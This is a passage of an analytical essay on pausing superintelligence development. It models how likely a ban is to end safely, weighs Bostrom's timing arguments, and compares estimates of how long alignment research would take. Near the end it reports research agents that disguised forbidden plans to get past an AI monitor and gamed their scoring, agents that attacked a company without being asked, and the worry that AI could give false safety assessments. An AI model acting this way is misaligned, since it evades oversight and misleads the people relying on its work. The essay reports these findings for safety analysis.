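The 2025 statement, which Hardin prints in full, says that the prohibition should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement makes these conditions necessary but does not say they are sufficient, which may be part of the reason people with quite different aims could sign it. Fry sees no need for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio speaks of advancing towards it safely. Another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The *Statement on Superintelligence* website reports 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

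Public support is easy to measure in one country, but it is hard to define for the whole world. According to Hardin, a US poll that the institute released with the statement found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement does not specify how much support would be enough, or whether people in every country would have to give it. Public support helps show whether the people exposed to the remaining risk have accepted it, but it does not show that a technology is safe.

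In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that he signed the statement because he thinks nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying, or of losing control over the future, is very low, though not zero. A secure state depends on that risk, but nobody can observe it directly, so a government that adopted his condition would still have to rely on research records and expert opinion.

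### Mistaken declarations of safety

Governments could therefore meet every published condition and still be wrong about having reached a secure end state. A case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in" shows how long such an error might go unnoticed. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance in the reasonable hope of overthrowing it. Advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, so the resistance may rationally keep hoping for the rest of human history.

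Greaves uses the case to argue that the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and that discovering the lock-in would only be evidence that it had happened. The same distinction applies to a mistaken declaration of safety. If governments lift a ban and a company then builds a superintelligence with a hidden flaw, humanity may lose control of its future without anyone noticing for years. Those years might be peaceful and prosperous, and people would probably take them as proof that lifting the ban was right.

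Regular reviews make this error more likely than it looks. Suppose that alignment methods do not work for superintelligence, and that each three-yearly review has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they do. If the reviews err independently, the chance of at least one false approval within thirty years is 65%. A treaty that required two approvals in a row would cut this to about 8%. The second review would help much less if both relied on the same flawed test or the same experts.

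If a ban stays in place after the danger has passed, people go without the benefits of advanced AI and remain exposed to diseases and disasters it might have prevented. But the next review can correct that mistake, while lifting the ban too early may be irreversible. Governments therefore have reason to require strong evidence that the danger has passed before they lift the ban, but not certainty, because the ban may fail while they wait for more evidence.

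Governments could also lift a ban in stages. The MIRI draft lets officials change the limits on training, subject to the Council's veto, so they could raise the limit a little, study the new systems for several years and lower it again if something went wrong. Each stage would provide evidence about more capable systems, which research below the old limit could not. This method works only while people can still reverse the last step. Before each increase, they would have to judge whether the next systems could prevent them from going back, and evidence from weaker systems might mislead them.

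## What delay achieves if the end state is not reached

A government that keeps a ban in place until it has better evidence is betting that the ban will last that long. The value of the delay depends on how likely the world is to reach a secure state in time and how dangerous the world is if it doesn't.

### The race between exit and collapse

Three events can end the wait behind a defeater. The world can reach the secure state, with a yearly chance μ (the exit rate). The defeater can stop holding, with a yearly chance λ (the collapse rate). Or a catastrophe can happen anyway, perhaps through nuclear war, with the yearly risk h. If the three rates are constant, the chance that exit comes first is its share of the total:

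P(exit) = μ/(μ + λ + h)

The average wait before one of the three happens is 1/(μ + λ + h) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a secure state would take thirty years on average (μ = 1/30), a ban would last twenty years on average (λ = 1/20), and h is 0.2% a year. This h amounts to 18% a century, slightly more than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks including AI, so it is probably too high for a world in which a ban is holding. With these values, the chance of exit is 39%, of collapse 59% and of catastrophe during the wait 2%. If the ban would last a hundred years on average (λ = 1/100), the chance of exit rises to 74%.

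Faster work helps about as much as a longer-lasting ban. Doubling the ban's average life from twenty years to forty raises the chance of exit from 39% to 55%, while halving the time the work takes raises it from 39% to 56%.

Constant rates are a simplification, since a ban may become firmer or weaker with age. The formula also leaves out any link between μ and λ. A commenter on *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if the world gets serious about a pause, its successes will be correlated. Suppose a serious world has an exit rate of 1/20 and a collapse rate of 1/100, while a half-hearted one has rates of 1/100 and 1/10. With the same h, the first has an 81% chance of exit and the second 9%. Someone unsure which world they live in might average these to 45%, which is far from the chance in either world.

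### The danger after a collapse

Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if nobody delays it, 2% if the world reaches the secure state first, and p if the defeater collapses. The total risk with a delay is

R = (h + 0.02μ + pλ)/(μ + λ + h)

The table gives this total for three values of p. In the last column, the work towards a secure state never succeeds, so μ is zero.

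| Risk after a collapse (p) | Ban lasts 20 years on average | Ban lasts 100 years on average | Ban lasts 20 years on average, no exit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 11.9% | 9.2% | 18.3% |
| 25% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 27.9% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 12.5% | 32.7% |

With a twenty-year ban, delay improves on the original 20% as long as p stays below about 29%. With a hundred-year ban, that limit rises to 64%, because exit usually comes before the ban ends. If exit never comes, p has to fall below 17% just to offset the other risks during the wait.

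Safety work during the delay lowers p. If it reduces the risk from building superintelligence by 3% a year, p averages about 15% over the possible dates of collapse in the first column. But if the collapse doubled that risk, p would be back at about 30% and the delay would have achieved nothing.

The usual reason to expect such a jump is overhang, the chips, money and ideas that pile up unused during a halt. Bostrom describes a pause during which hardware and algorithms keep improving. When it ends, developers can use all the improvements at once, and society has had no chance to adapt to systems of intermediate strength. Suppose better chips and algorithms triple every year what a given budget can train. After a five-year halt, the first developer to resume could build a system with 243 times the effective computing power of the last one. Without the halt, that growth would have come in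 five yearly steps, with a year after each to find faults. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them any longer.

The size of the overhang depends on what the ban covers. A ban on large training runs alone would let chip production and research continue. The MIRI draft also restricts research and monitors chips, so the overhang would be smaller, and companies that had lost their investors would need time to start again. Preventing all progress would still be hard, because a few people with an ordinary computer may be enough to develop a good idea.

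Delay can also reduce caution. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. All of these would raise p. Other effects he lists would raise h instead. A longer wait prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI, and the apparatus that enforces a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

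Several of these objections apply to pauses that governments design badly or fail to enforce, so they are as much reasons to design a pause well as to avoid one. Military AI projects and careless developers may also emerge if no one tries to pause.

A pause may also last too long. Bostrom compares a decision-maker who keeps postponing a launch to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but perhaps not if a single international body has wide discretion over the launch date. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, observes that governments and scientists have lifted some moratoria quickly, while others have become indefinite bans. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI would probably do more harm than good.

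### When to stop waiting

Now suppose that the defeater is secure and humanity can choose when to build superintelligence. Let b be the yearly background risk, which a successful launch would remove, and let the risk of the launch itself start at p₀ and fall at rate g. The chance of surviving until year t and then launching successfully is

W(t) = exp(−bt) × (1 − p), where p = p₀ exp(−gt)

One more year of waiting reduces the launch risk by about gp. It also brings a background risk of b, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so its cost is b(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile while gp is larger than b(1 − p), and the two are equal when

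p = b/(b + g)

This is the best time to launch. If p₀ is already below b/(b + g), the best delay is zero. Otherwise it is (1/g) × ln(p₀(b + g)/b) years.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) has the same solution. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. The proportional rate here is the growth rate of the chance of success, 1 − p, which is gp/(1 − p). Setting that equal to b gives the formula above. In Binder's example, background risk is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

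With a starting risk of 20%, g at 10% and b at 0.2%, the stopping point is about 2% and the best delay is about 23 years, which raises the chance of success from 80% to nearly 94%. The exact length of the delay matters much less than the decision to wait at all, because a ten-year delay already gives 91% and a fifty-year delay gives 90%. But if b is 2.5%, the stopping point equals the starting risk of 20%, so there is no reason to wait.

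The value of b depends on whose survival counts. Humanity as a whole faces a small yearly chance of extinction, but a government may face a much larger chance of being destroyed in a war. If that chance were 1% a year, the government would launch at a risk of 9%. Binder concludes that a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity by lowering the launch risk to a level that a selfish government accepts but humanity should not.

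Binder's model leaves out the possibility that the defeater collapses during the wait. If a collapse simply forces a launch at the current risk, the stopping point stays the same, because the forced launch is no worse than a voluntary one on the same day. But suppose overhang multiplies the risk by k when the collapse comes. Each year of waiting then has an extra expected cost of λ(k − 1)p, and the stopping point becomes

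p = b/(b + g − λ(k − 1))

If a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year and its collapse would double the danger, that risk cancels half of the 10% annual safety gain, and the best delay falls from 23 years to about 16. If a collapse would triple the danger, the risk cancels the whole gain, and humanity should not wait at all. A fragile ban is therefore worth trying if its collapse would do little extra damage, but it can be a mistake if overhang makes a collapse much more dangerous.

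### Bostrom's case for short delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the best delay for people alive now. He calls this a person-affecting perspective; an impersonal one would also count everyone who might live later. The background risk for these existing people is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

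He starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

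so x can be as high as 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation shows only that launching superintelligence is better than never having it. To choose a launch date, Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year before the launch, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The table shows some of the delays he finds best.

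| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58.1 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

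Long waits are best when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little before people die. The 8.1 months differ slightly from the zero in the simpler calculation because people in Bostrom's model still face a small chance of death after a successful launch, and because he converts a 10% yearly fall into a slightly higher continuous rate.

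The death rate of 2.5% makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The constant 2.5% rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people now alive are not yet old. With b at 0.75%, the simple rule gives a stopping point of 7% and a delay of about ten years, whereas 2.5% gave no delay. The present population's death rate would rise as it aged, so this correction matters less for delays of several decades.

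Some of Bostrom's other adjustments lengthen the best delay, and others shorten it. If people discount later years by 3% a year, the 8.1 months become 2.6 years. For a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the same discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, but it returns to zero if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. He also finds that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

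Even the longer delays end at a high level of risk. In a version of Bostrom's model with discounting, better lives and some risk aversion, people launch at a risk of 18–22% whenever the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year.

### A pause before or after AGI

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He separates the years before anyone can build AGI (Phase 1) from a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely (Phase 2). Researchers have to work on weaker systems in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 they can test the AGI itself, keep it confined and perhaps use it to help with their research. He expects rapid progress early in Phase 2, then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

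In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available immediately, and risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%, and another five years would lower it only to about 8%. If risk fell at a steady 5% a year, reaching 10.5% would take more than twelve years. He finds a pause of 1.3 years best for a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years best for a risk of 80% or more.

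If AGI would otherwise take ten years, he often finds that speeding up Phase 1 and then pausing is best for existing people, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the outcome further if decision-makers act on the results, deploying a system early if it keeps passing and delaying it if it fails.

This is close to the opposite of the MIRI plan, which would stop before AGI and use the time for research. The disagreement is partly about whether people could control an AGI long enough to study it. If they could not, the valuable pause in Phase 2 would never happen, and rushing through Phase 1 would only have made the danger arrive sooner.

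Who pauses also matters. Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading developer, which needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so such a pause could not last 1.3 years unless competitors also paused. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but with more risk of becoming permanent. If two countries are equally advanced, he suggests that they agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle.

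### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom considers only existing people, so his results offer little guidance on how long humanity should wait if future generations matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this restriction striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to direct attention to the far future. He also objects that Bostrom counts well-being but largely ignores what people want. Many people care about what happens after their deaths, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a launch should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom does not discuss.

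Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that an overall judgement would have to include other considerations. This answers the charge that he recommends gambling with extinction, but it also means that the 97% threshold does not show how much risk society should accept. In a footnote he allows that the risk could instead be the expected share of the population that dies. The simple calculation would then favour killing 96% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would refuse, for reasons of fairness that the calculation leaves out.

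Even a little concern for later generations can delay the best launch date by years. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, existing people do best to launch after 8.1 months, at a risk of nearly 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait almost eleven years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

On a fully impersonal view, b depends on the risk that humanity itself is destroyed rather than on individual deaths, so the best delay can be very long. If the background risk is 0.01% a year and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, the best delay is about 300 years. Bostrom himself pointed out in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view if they lower existential risk. But a ban with a 1% yearly chance of collapse has only a 5% chance of lasting 300 years,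 so the best delay may be far longer than any ban can last.

### The value of extra years

Delaying a catastrophe has some value even if the delay doesn't make it less likely. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone no matter when someone builds it, a one-year delay adds an expected 0.2 years to each person's life, assuming that a successful launch would not lengthen lives. That is 1.6 billion years of life for 8 billion people. If catastrophe were certain, the delay would add 8 billion years.

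On Bostrom's assumptions about longevity, the same delay loses far more years of life than it gains. Everybody gains the extra year, which adds up to 8 billion years, but the 62 million people who die during it lose an 80% chance of living 1,400 years, an expected loss of about 69 billion years. People who disagree about how much a delay is worth may therefore agree about the risk and disagree only about what superintelligence would do for medicine.

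Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that the best pause in his immediate-AGI scenario, with a starting risk of 80%, is 6.3 years. If the death rate before launch fell to the level he expects after launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 at a lower discount rate. Progress against ageing would therefore make a long ban much easier to justify to the people living under it.

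### Safety research during a pause

These calculations all assume that safety research continues during a delay. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause could nearly halt that research. Before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thinks their theories did little good and may have misled the field. She expects a pause to bring another such "winter", in which false but plausible ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them. She also fears that a pause would make later progress more abrupt, leaving researchers less time to learn from each system before the next one arrives.

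If she is right about the research, a pause achieves very little. With a background risk of 0.2% a year and a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is 18 years, and it raises the chance of success from 80.0% to 80.4%. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year instead, the best delay raises the chance of success to nearly 94%.

Her historical comparison is weaker for a pause that begins now, because researchers would keep the existing language models, which are far more useful to study than anything they had before 2020. The failure of early theories is also poor evidence that alignment is easy or that current methods are working, since most approaches to a hard problem fail. Some critics doubt her examples of recent progress because training a model to be polite and helpful may change how it behaves without giving it the right goals. Still, her argument probably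 counts against a very long halt, since experiments on the same systems are likely to become less valuable over time.

Defenders of a pause answer the concern about abrupt progress by saying they want the pause to hold until stronger international rules are ready, rather than to end after a while with every limit removed. Belrose replies that nobody can assume those rules will follow. In the race between exit and collapse, her critics expect the pause to raise μ, while she expects it to collapse first.

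She would oppose a global pause even if it would work, because she thinks enforcing it would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny. In discussion of the essay, she put that risk at roughly 30–40% and the existential risk from technical failures of alignment at only 1–2%. If those estimates are right, no amount of safety research could justify a global pause. Her critics reject both estimates. They point out that inspections and treaties have kept nuclear weapons mostly contained without producing a world dictatorship, and see no reason why limits on AI training would need a much more powerful enforcer.

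## How long a pause would have to last

A ban helps most if the work done during it is finished before the ban collapses. Published estimates of how long that work would take range from a year or two to more than three centuries.

### The estimates and the reasons for them

The shortest estimate comes from Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models have these abilities, so he thinks researchers can learn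 a great deal from them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the extra time on better-run operations, alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

An essay by six people, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls for spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In that time, people would have to address government policy and concentration of power as well as loss of control over AI.

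*A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with the risk of extinction from AI, would first stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. During that time, countries would set up an oversight system able to survive their rivalries, and scientists would then work out how to measure intelligence and design AI that is safe from the start. The plan is long partly because its stages come one after another.

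Scher and colleagues give no single figure for the MIRI agreement. They think a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. Because it is uncertain how hard alignment is, they think governments should prepare for decades. Leaders can end a long agreement early if they decide a shorter halt is acceptable, but a five-year agreement may be hard to extend. Even decades might be too short, since good information security alone could take years to build and nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough.

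The longest figures come from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* estimates that aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) would take a hundred years if humanity could fail and try again without limit. It predicts that without retries, even three hundred years of work would end in a wrong answer.

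The estimates conflict less than they first appear to. Amodei claims that two years would help a great deal with alignment, not that they would solve it, and Scher and colleagues agree that a short pause might help. They differ over how much risk is tolerable when a pause ends. Amodei also wants a pause that preserves the American lead in AI, which limits its length regardless of how much time the research needs.

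The table shows how a short pause can be valuable even if it is probably inadequate. It assumes the work towards a secure state has the same chance of finishing each year. If the work takes m years on average, the chance of finishing within T years is 1 − exp(−T/m). The bottom row is for someone who finds all three averages equally credible.

| Average time the work takes | 2-year pause | 5-year pause | 20-year pause | 100-year pause |
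|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | 49% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 30 years | 6% | 15% | 49% | 96% |
| 300 years | 0.7% | 1.7% | 6% | 28% |
| Any of the three | 19% | 33% | 52% | 75% |

For this undecided person, the chance of success reaches one in three after five years, but it rises by only 23 percentage points between year 20 and year 100. Most of the early gain comes from the possibility that the problem is fairly easy.

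Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and has to believe it because it is the only justification for Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence. His point about Amodei's motives means that the two-year estimate needs support from evidence about the research itself, but it doesn't show that two years would be too short.

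### What alignment research needs

Alignment research needs more than calendar time. Some of the thinking has to happen in sequence because later ideas depend on earlier ones. Other work goes faster with more researchers. Experiments need chips and take time to run, and their results may be misleading unless researchers have models capable enough to show the problems that matter. Researchers also need to find out when they are wrong.

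In an invented example, a research programme would take today's researchers a hundred years: 20 years of sequential thought, 70 years of work that more people could share, and 10 years of waiting for experiments. Ten times as many researchers would finish it in 37 years. AI systems that did the shareable work a hundred times as fast and the sequential thinking ten times as fast would finish it in about 13 years, most of them spent waiting for experiments. If the experiments also took a tenth as long, the programme would take less than four years. People who agree about the amount of work could therefore disagree about the length of a pause by a factor of 25.

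Working faster does not help if researchers cannot safely run the experiment that would expose their mistake. The page on the book's website illustrates this with astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth and gave up the idea only after Galileo's telescope showed moons going round Jupiter. Astronomers survived being wrong, but with superintelligence, researchers might first learn from the system destroying humanity that a popular theory of alignment was false.

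Being able to retry can matter more than having extra time. If each new theory of alignment has a 10% chance of being right and each trial takes five years, a hundred years allows twenty trials and an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. If humanity has only one trial, three hundred years of careful thought would have to raise that theory's chance of being right from 10% to 88% to do as well.

Much therefore depends on whether failures in weaker systems count as trials. Amodei treats them as very informative. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, and wants every company to act as if the incident had happened to it. According to the website, the vital evidence comes only from seeing what happens when AI becomes radically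 smarter. The July incident revealed faults that developers can try to correct, so it was a trial of sorts. But a method that fixed those faults could still fail in a system that could understand the method and work around it.

Each kind of pause supplies some of what the research needs and withholds the rest.

| Kind of pause | Time for sequential thought | Researchers | Computing for experiments | Models to study | Chances to learn from failure |
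|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of one or two years | Little | Companies can move staff to safety work | Plentiful | Current models and somewhat stronger ones | Real incidents, with rising stakes |
| Slowdown over a decade | More | Time to train newcomers | Plentiful | Each new generation in turn | Real incidents, further apart |
| MIRI's halt | Decades | AI developers could change fields, but some research is illegal | Available under monitoring | Existing models and small new ones | Failures of existing models |
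| Ban on all machine learning | As long as the ban lasts | Mainly theorists | None for machine learning | None | None |

MIRI's halt would leave room for experiments, because people could still train new models using fewer than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of up to 10²² operations would not need approval, and inspectors would check that larger ones used only approved methods. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A halt would free many of them for safety research if somebody paid them to do it.

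### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems might shorten the pause by doing some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much they can already do in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten faults in small language models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards).

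For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents posted their findings on a shared forum before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

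The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

For example, a model that raises its score on an honesty test from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that did very well on two tests but failed to improve a third would score zero, which discouraged the agents from specialising in one test.

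The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. Agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

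The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. They could learn from each result and try again, while the human participants had one attempt. The agents' best method was also selected from about 150, so luck raised its score, and the human participants may not represent the strongest researchers. The difference in cost may matter more than which side scored higher, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

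A second experiment was closer to what AI companies would need. A somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result does not show that one model can align its successor in general, because the early version had already had some alignment-relevant training and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

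A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as successes came from cheating. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that more determined agents might tamper with the scoring.

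This kind of research could probably continue during MIRI's halt. Opus 4.8 already exists, and by a rough calculation, training for all 1,601 attempts combined used less computing power than the agreement would allow in a single run without approval. But the limits on research would have to permit the methods.

However, the study was fast because its experiments were short. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and researchers may need many of these long runs to observe them. Five agents that try 150 methods need thirty rounds. If each round took a month instead of half an hour of training, they would need two and a half years for one fault. Capabilities might advance faster in the meantime, because developers can measure them more easily.

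A deeper objection is that nobody can score some of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but false assessment of safety even if they don't sabotage the research. People have to judge what an experiment on a weak model implies for a stronger one, and they are often wrong about such questions. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers teaches them to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones people are least likely to catch. In other fields, later research usually exposes mistakes, but here people may discover the mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

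A large amount of research may add less confidence than it appears to. If ten studies would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But the studies might all rely on one theory about how AI systems behave, and all fail if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss the danger is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse because copies of one model share its training and blind spots.

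Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, explained the difficulty in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level, and all current evidence comes from AI below that level. He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where a model had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems, because its good behaviour had not carried over to the new task.

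The poetry model shows that good behaviour can fail to generalise, not that it usually does, and Irving thinks the companies' plans could work. He also hopes that AI will speed up theoretical research, where it can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Researchers can use theory to study the problems of superhuman systems without building one, but they still have to decide whether the mathematical model resembles the real system. A correct proof about the wrong model would give them false confidence.

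Automation could therefore cut years of measurable work to months but barely speed up the hardest judgements. A pause of a few years might be enough if those judgements turn out to be easy, or if researchers learn to break them into parts that people can check. Otherwise, the remaining work may still take decades.

### Making people better at the research

A slower alternative is to improve the researchers. Drugs, brain implants or genetic selection might one day produce people much better at science than anyone alive. They could help with the judgements that AI systems can't be trusted to make, and their motives would be easier to understand than an AI's.

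The genetic route would take at least as long as children take to grow up. If scientists needed ten years to develop a safe method, and the first children needed another twenty-five to become researchers, the pause would have to last thirty-five years before those children began their research. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 17% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 70% chance. Treatments for adults could work sooner, but no existing treatment turns a good scientist into a far better one, so any estimate of when they would be ready is a guess.

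Enhancement would help people think better, but it would not give them more chances to fail safely. Even brilliant astronomers before Galileo were limited by not having a telescope. Some enhanced people might also want to build superintelligence early, perhaps for a government that had paid for their enhancement.

### Fixed terms, conditions and slowdowns

A pause can end on a set date, end when some condition is met, or be a slowdown with no end date. The 2023 open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

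If a pause has a fixed end date, governments can easily check whether the date has passed, and companies may accept the sacrifice more readily. But companies can also spend the pause preparing to restart on the first permitted day, and a date chosen now would almost certainly be wrong. If the necessary work took three years on average, a twenty-year pause would last about seventeen years too long. If the work took thirty years on average, there would be an even chance that the pause ended before it was finished.

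Tying the end of the pause to a condition avoids both errors in principle, because the pause lasts until the work is done. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposals describes a long moratorium that would give humanity time to understand AI well enough to solve the safety problems with confidence. However, someone could falsely declare AI safe, and people under the ban may have no idea when it will end.

Regular reviews could combine a date with a condition, but the length of the pause would depend heavily on what happens if the parties deadlock. The MIRI draft lets either the United States or China prolong the ban. If renewal instead required both countries to agree, either could end the ban by refusing. That rule might persuade more governments to sign, but a long pause would then require the two rivals to agree repeatedly.

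MIRI suggests using a short pause to set up the controls that a longer, stable moratorium would need. Irving describes a more limited version, in which developers who are close to training a very dangerous model stop for at least a few months and move resources to safety. They could then adopt safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which competition would otherwise discourage. He also supports a longer international pause if governments can arrange one. He thinks the economy would keep growing during it, because people have barely begun to learn how to use existing models and might still be finding better uses for them after ten years.

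A slowdown doesn't require choosing the right moment to stop or restart, and it still provides new models for research. In November 2026 Amodei called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal limits on speed instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under his proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, or block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for those levels.

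Without extensions, the waiting periods are short. Even if each wait delayed the next model by a full 90 days, gaining one or two years would take four to eight generations of models, and a decade would take about forty. The rule that ties capability to safety could produce much longer delays, because a developer that made no progress on safety would have to stop, turning the slowdown into a conditional pause.

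A limit on speed is also harder to inspect than a total ban on large training runs. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposal with the arms control agreements that capped the number of missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could see the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

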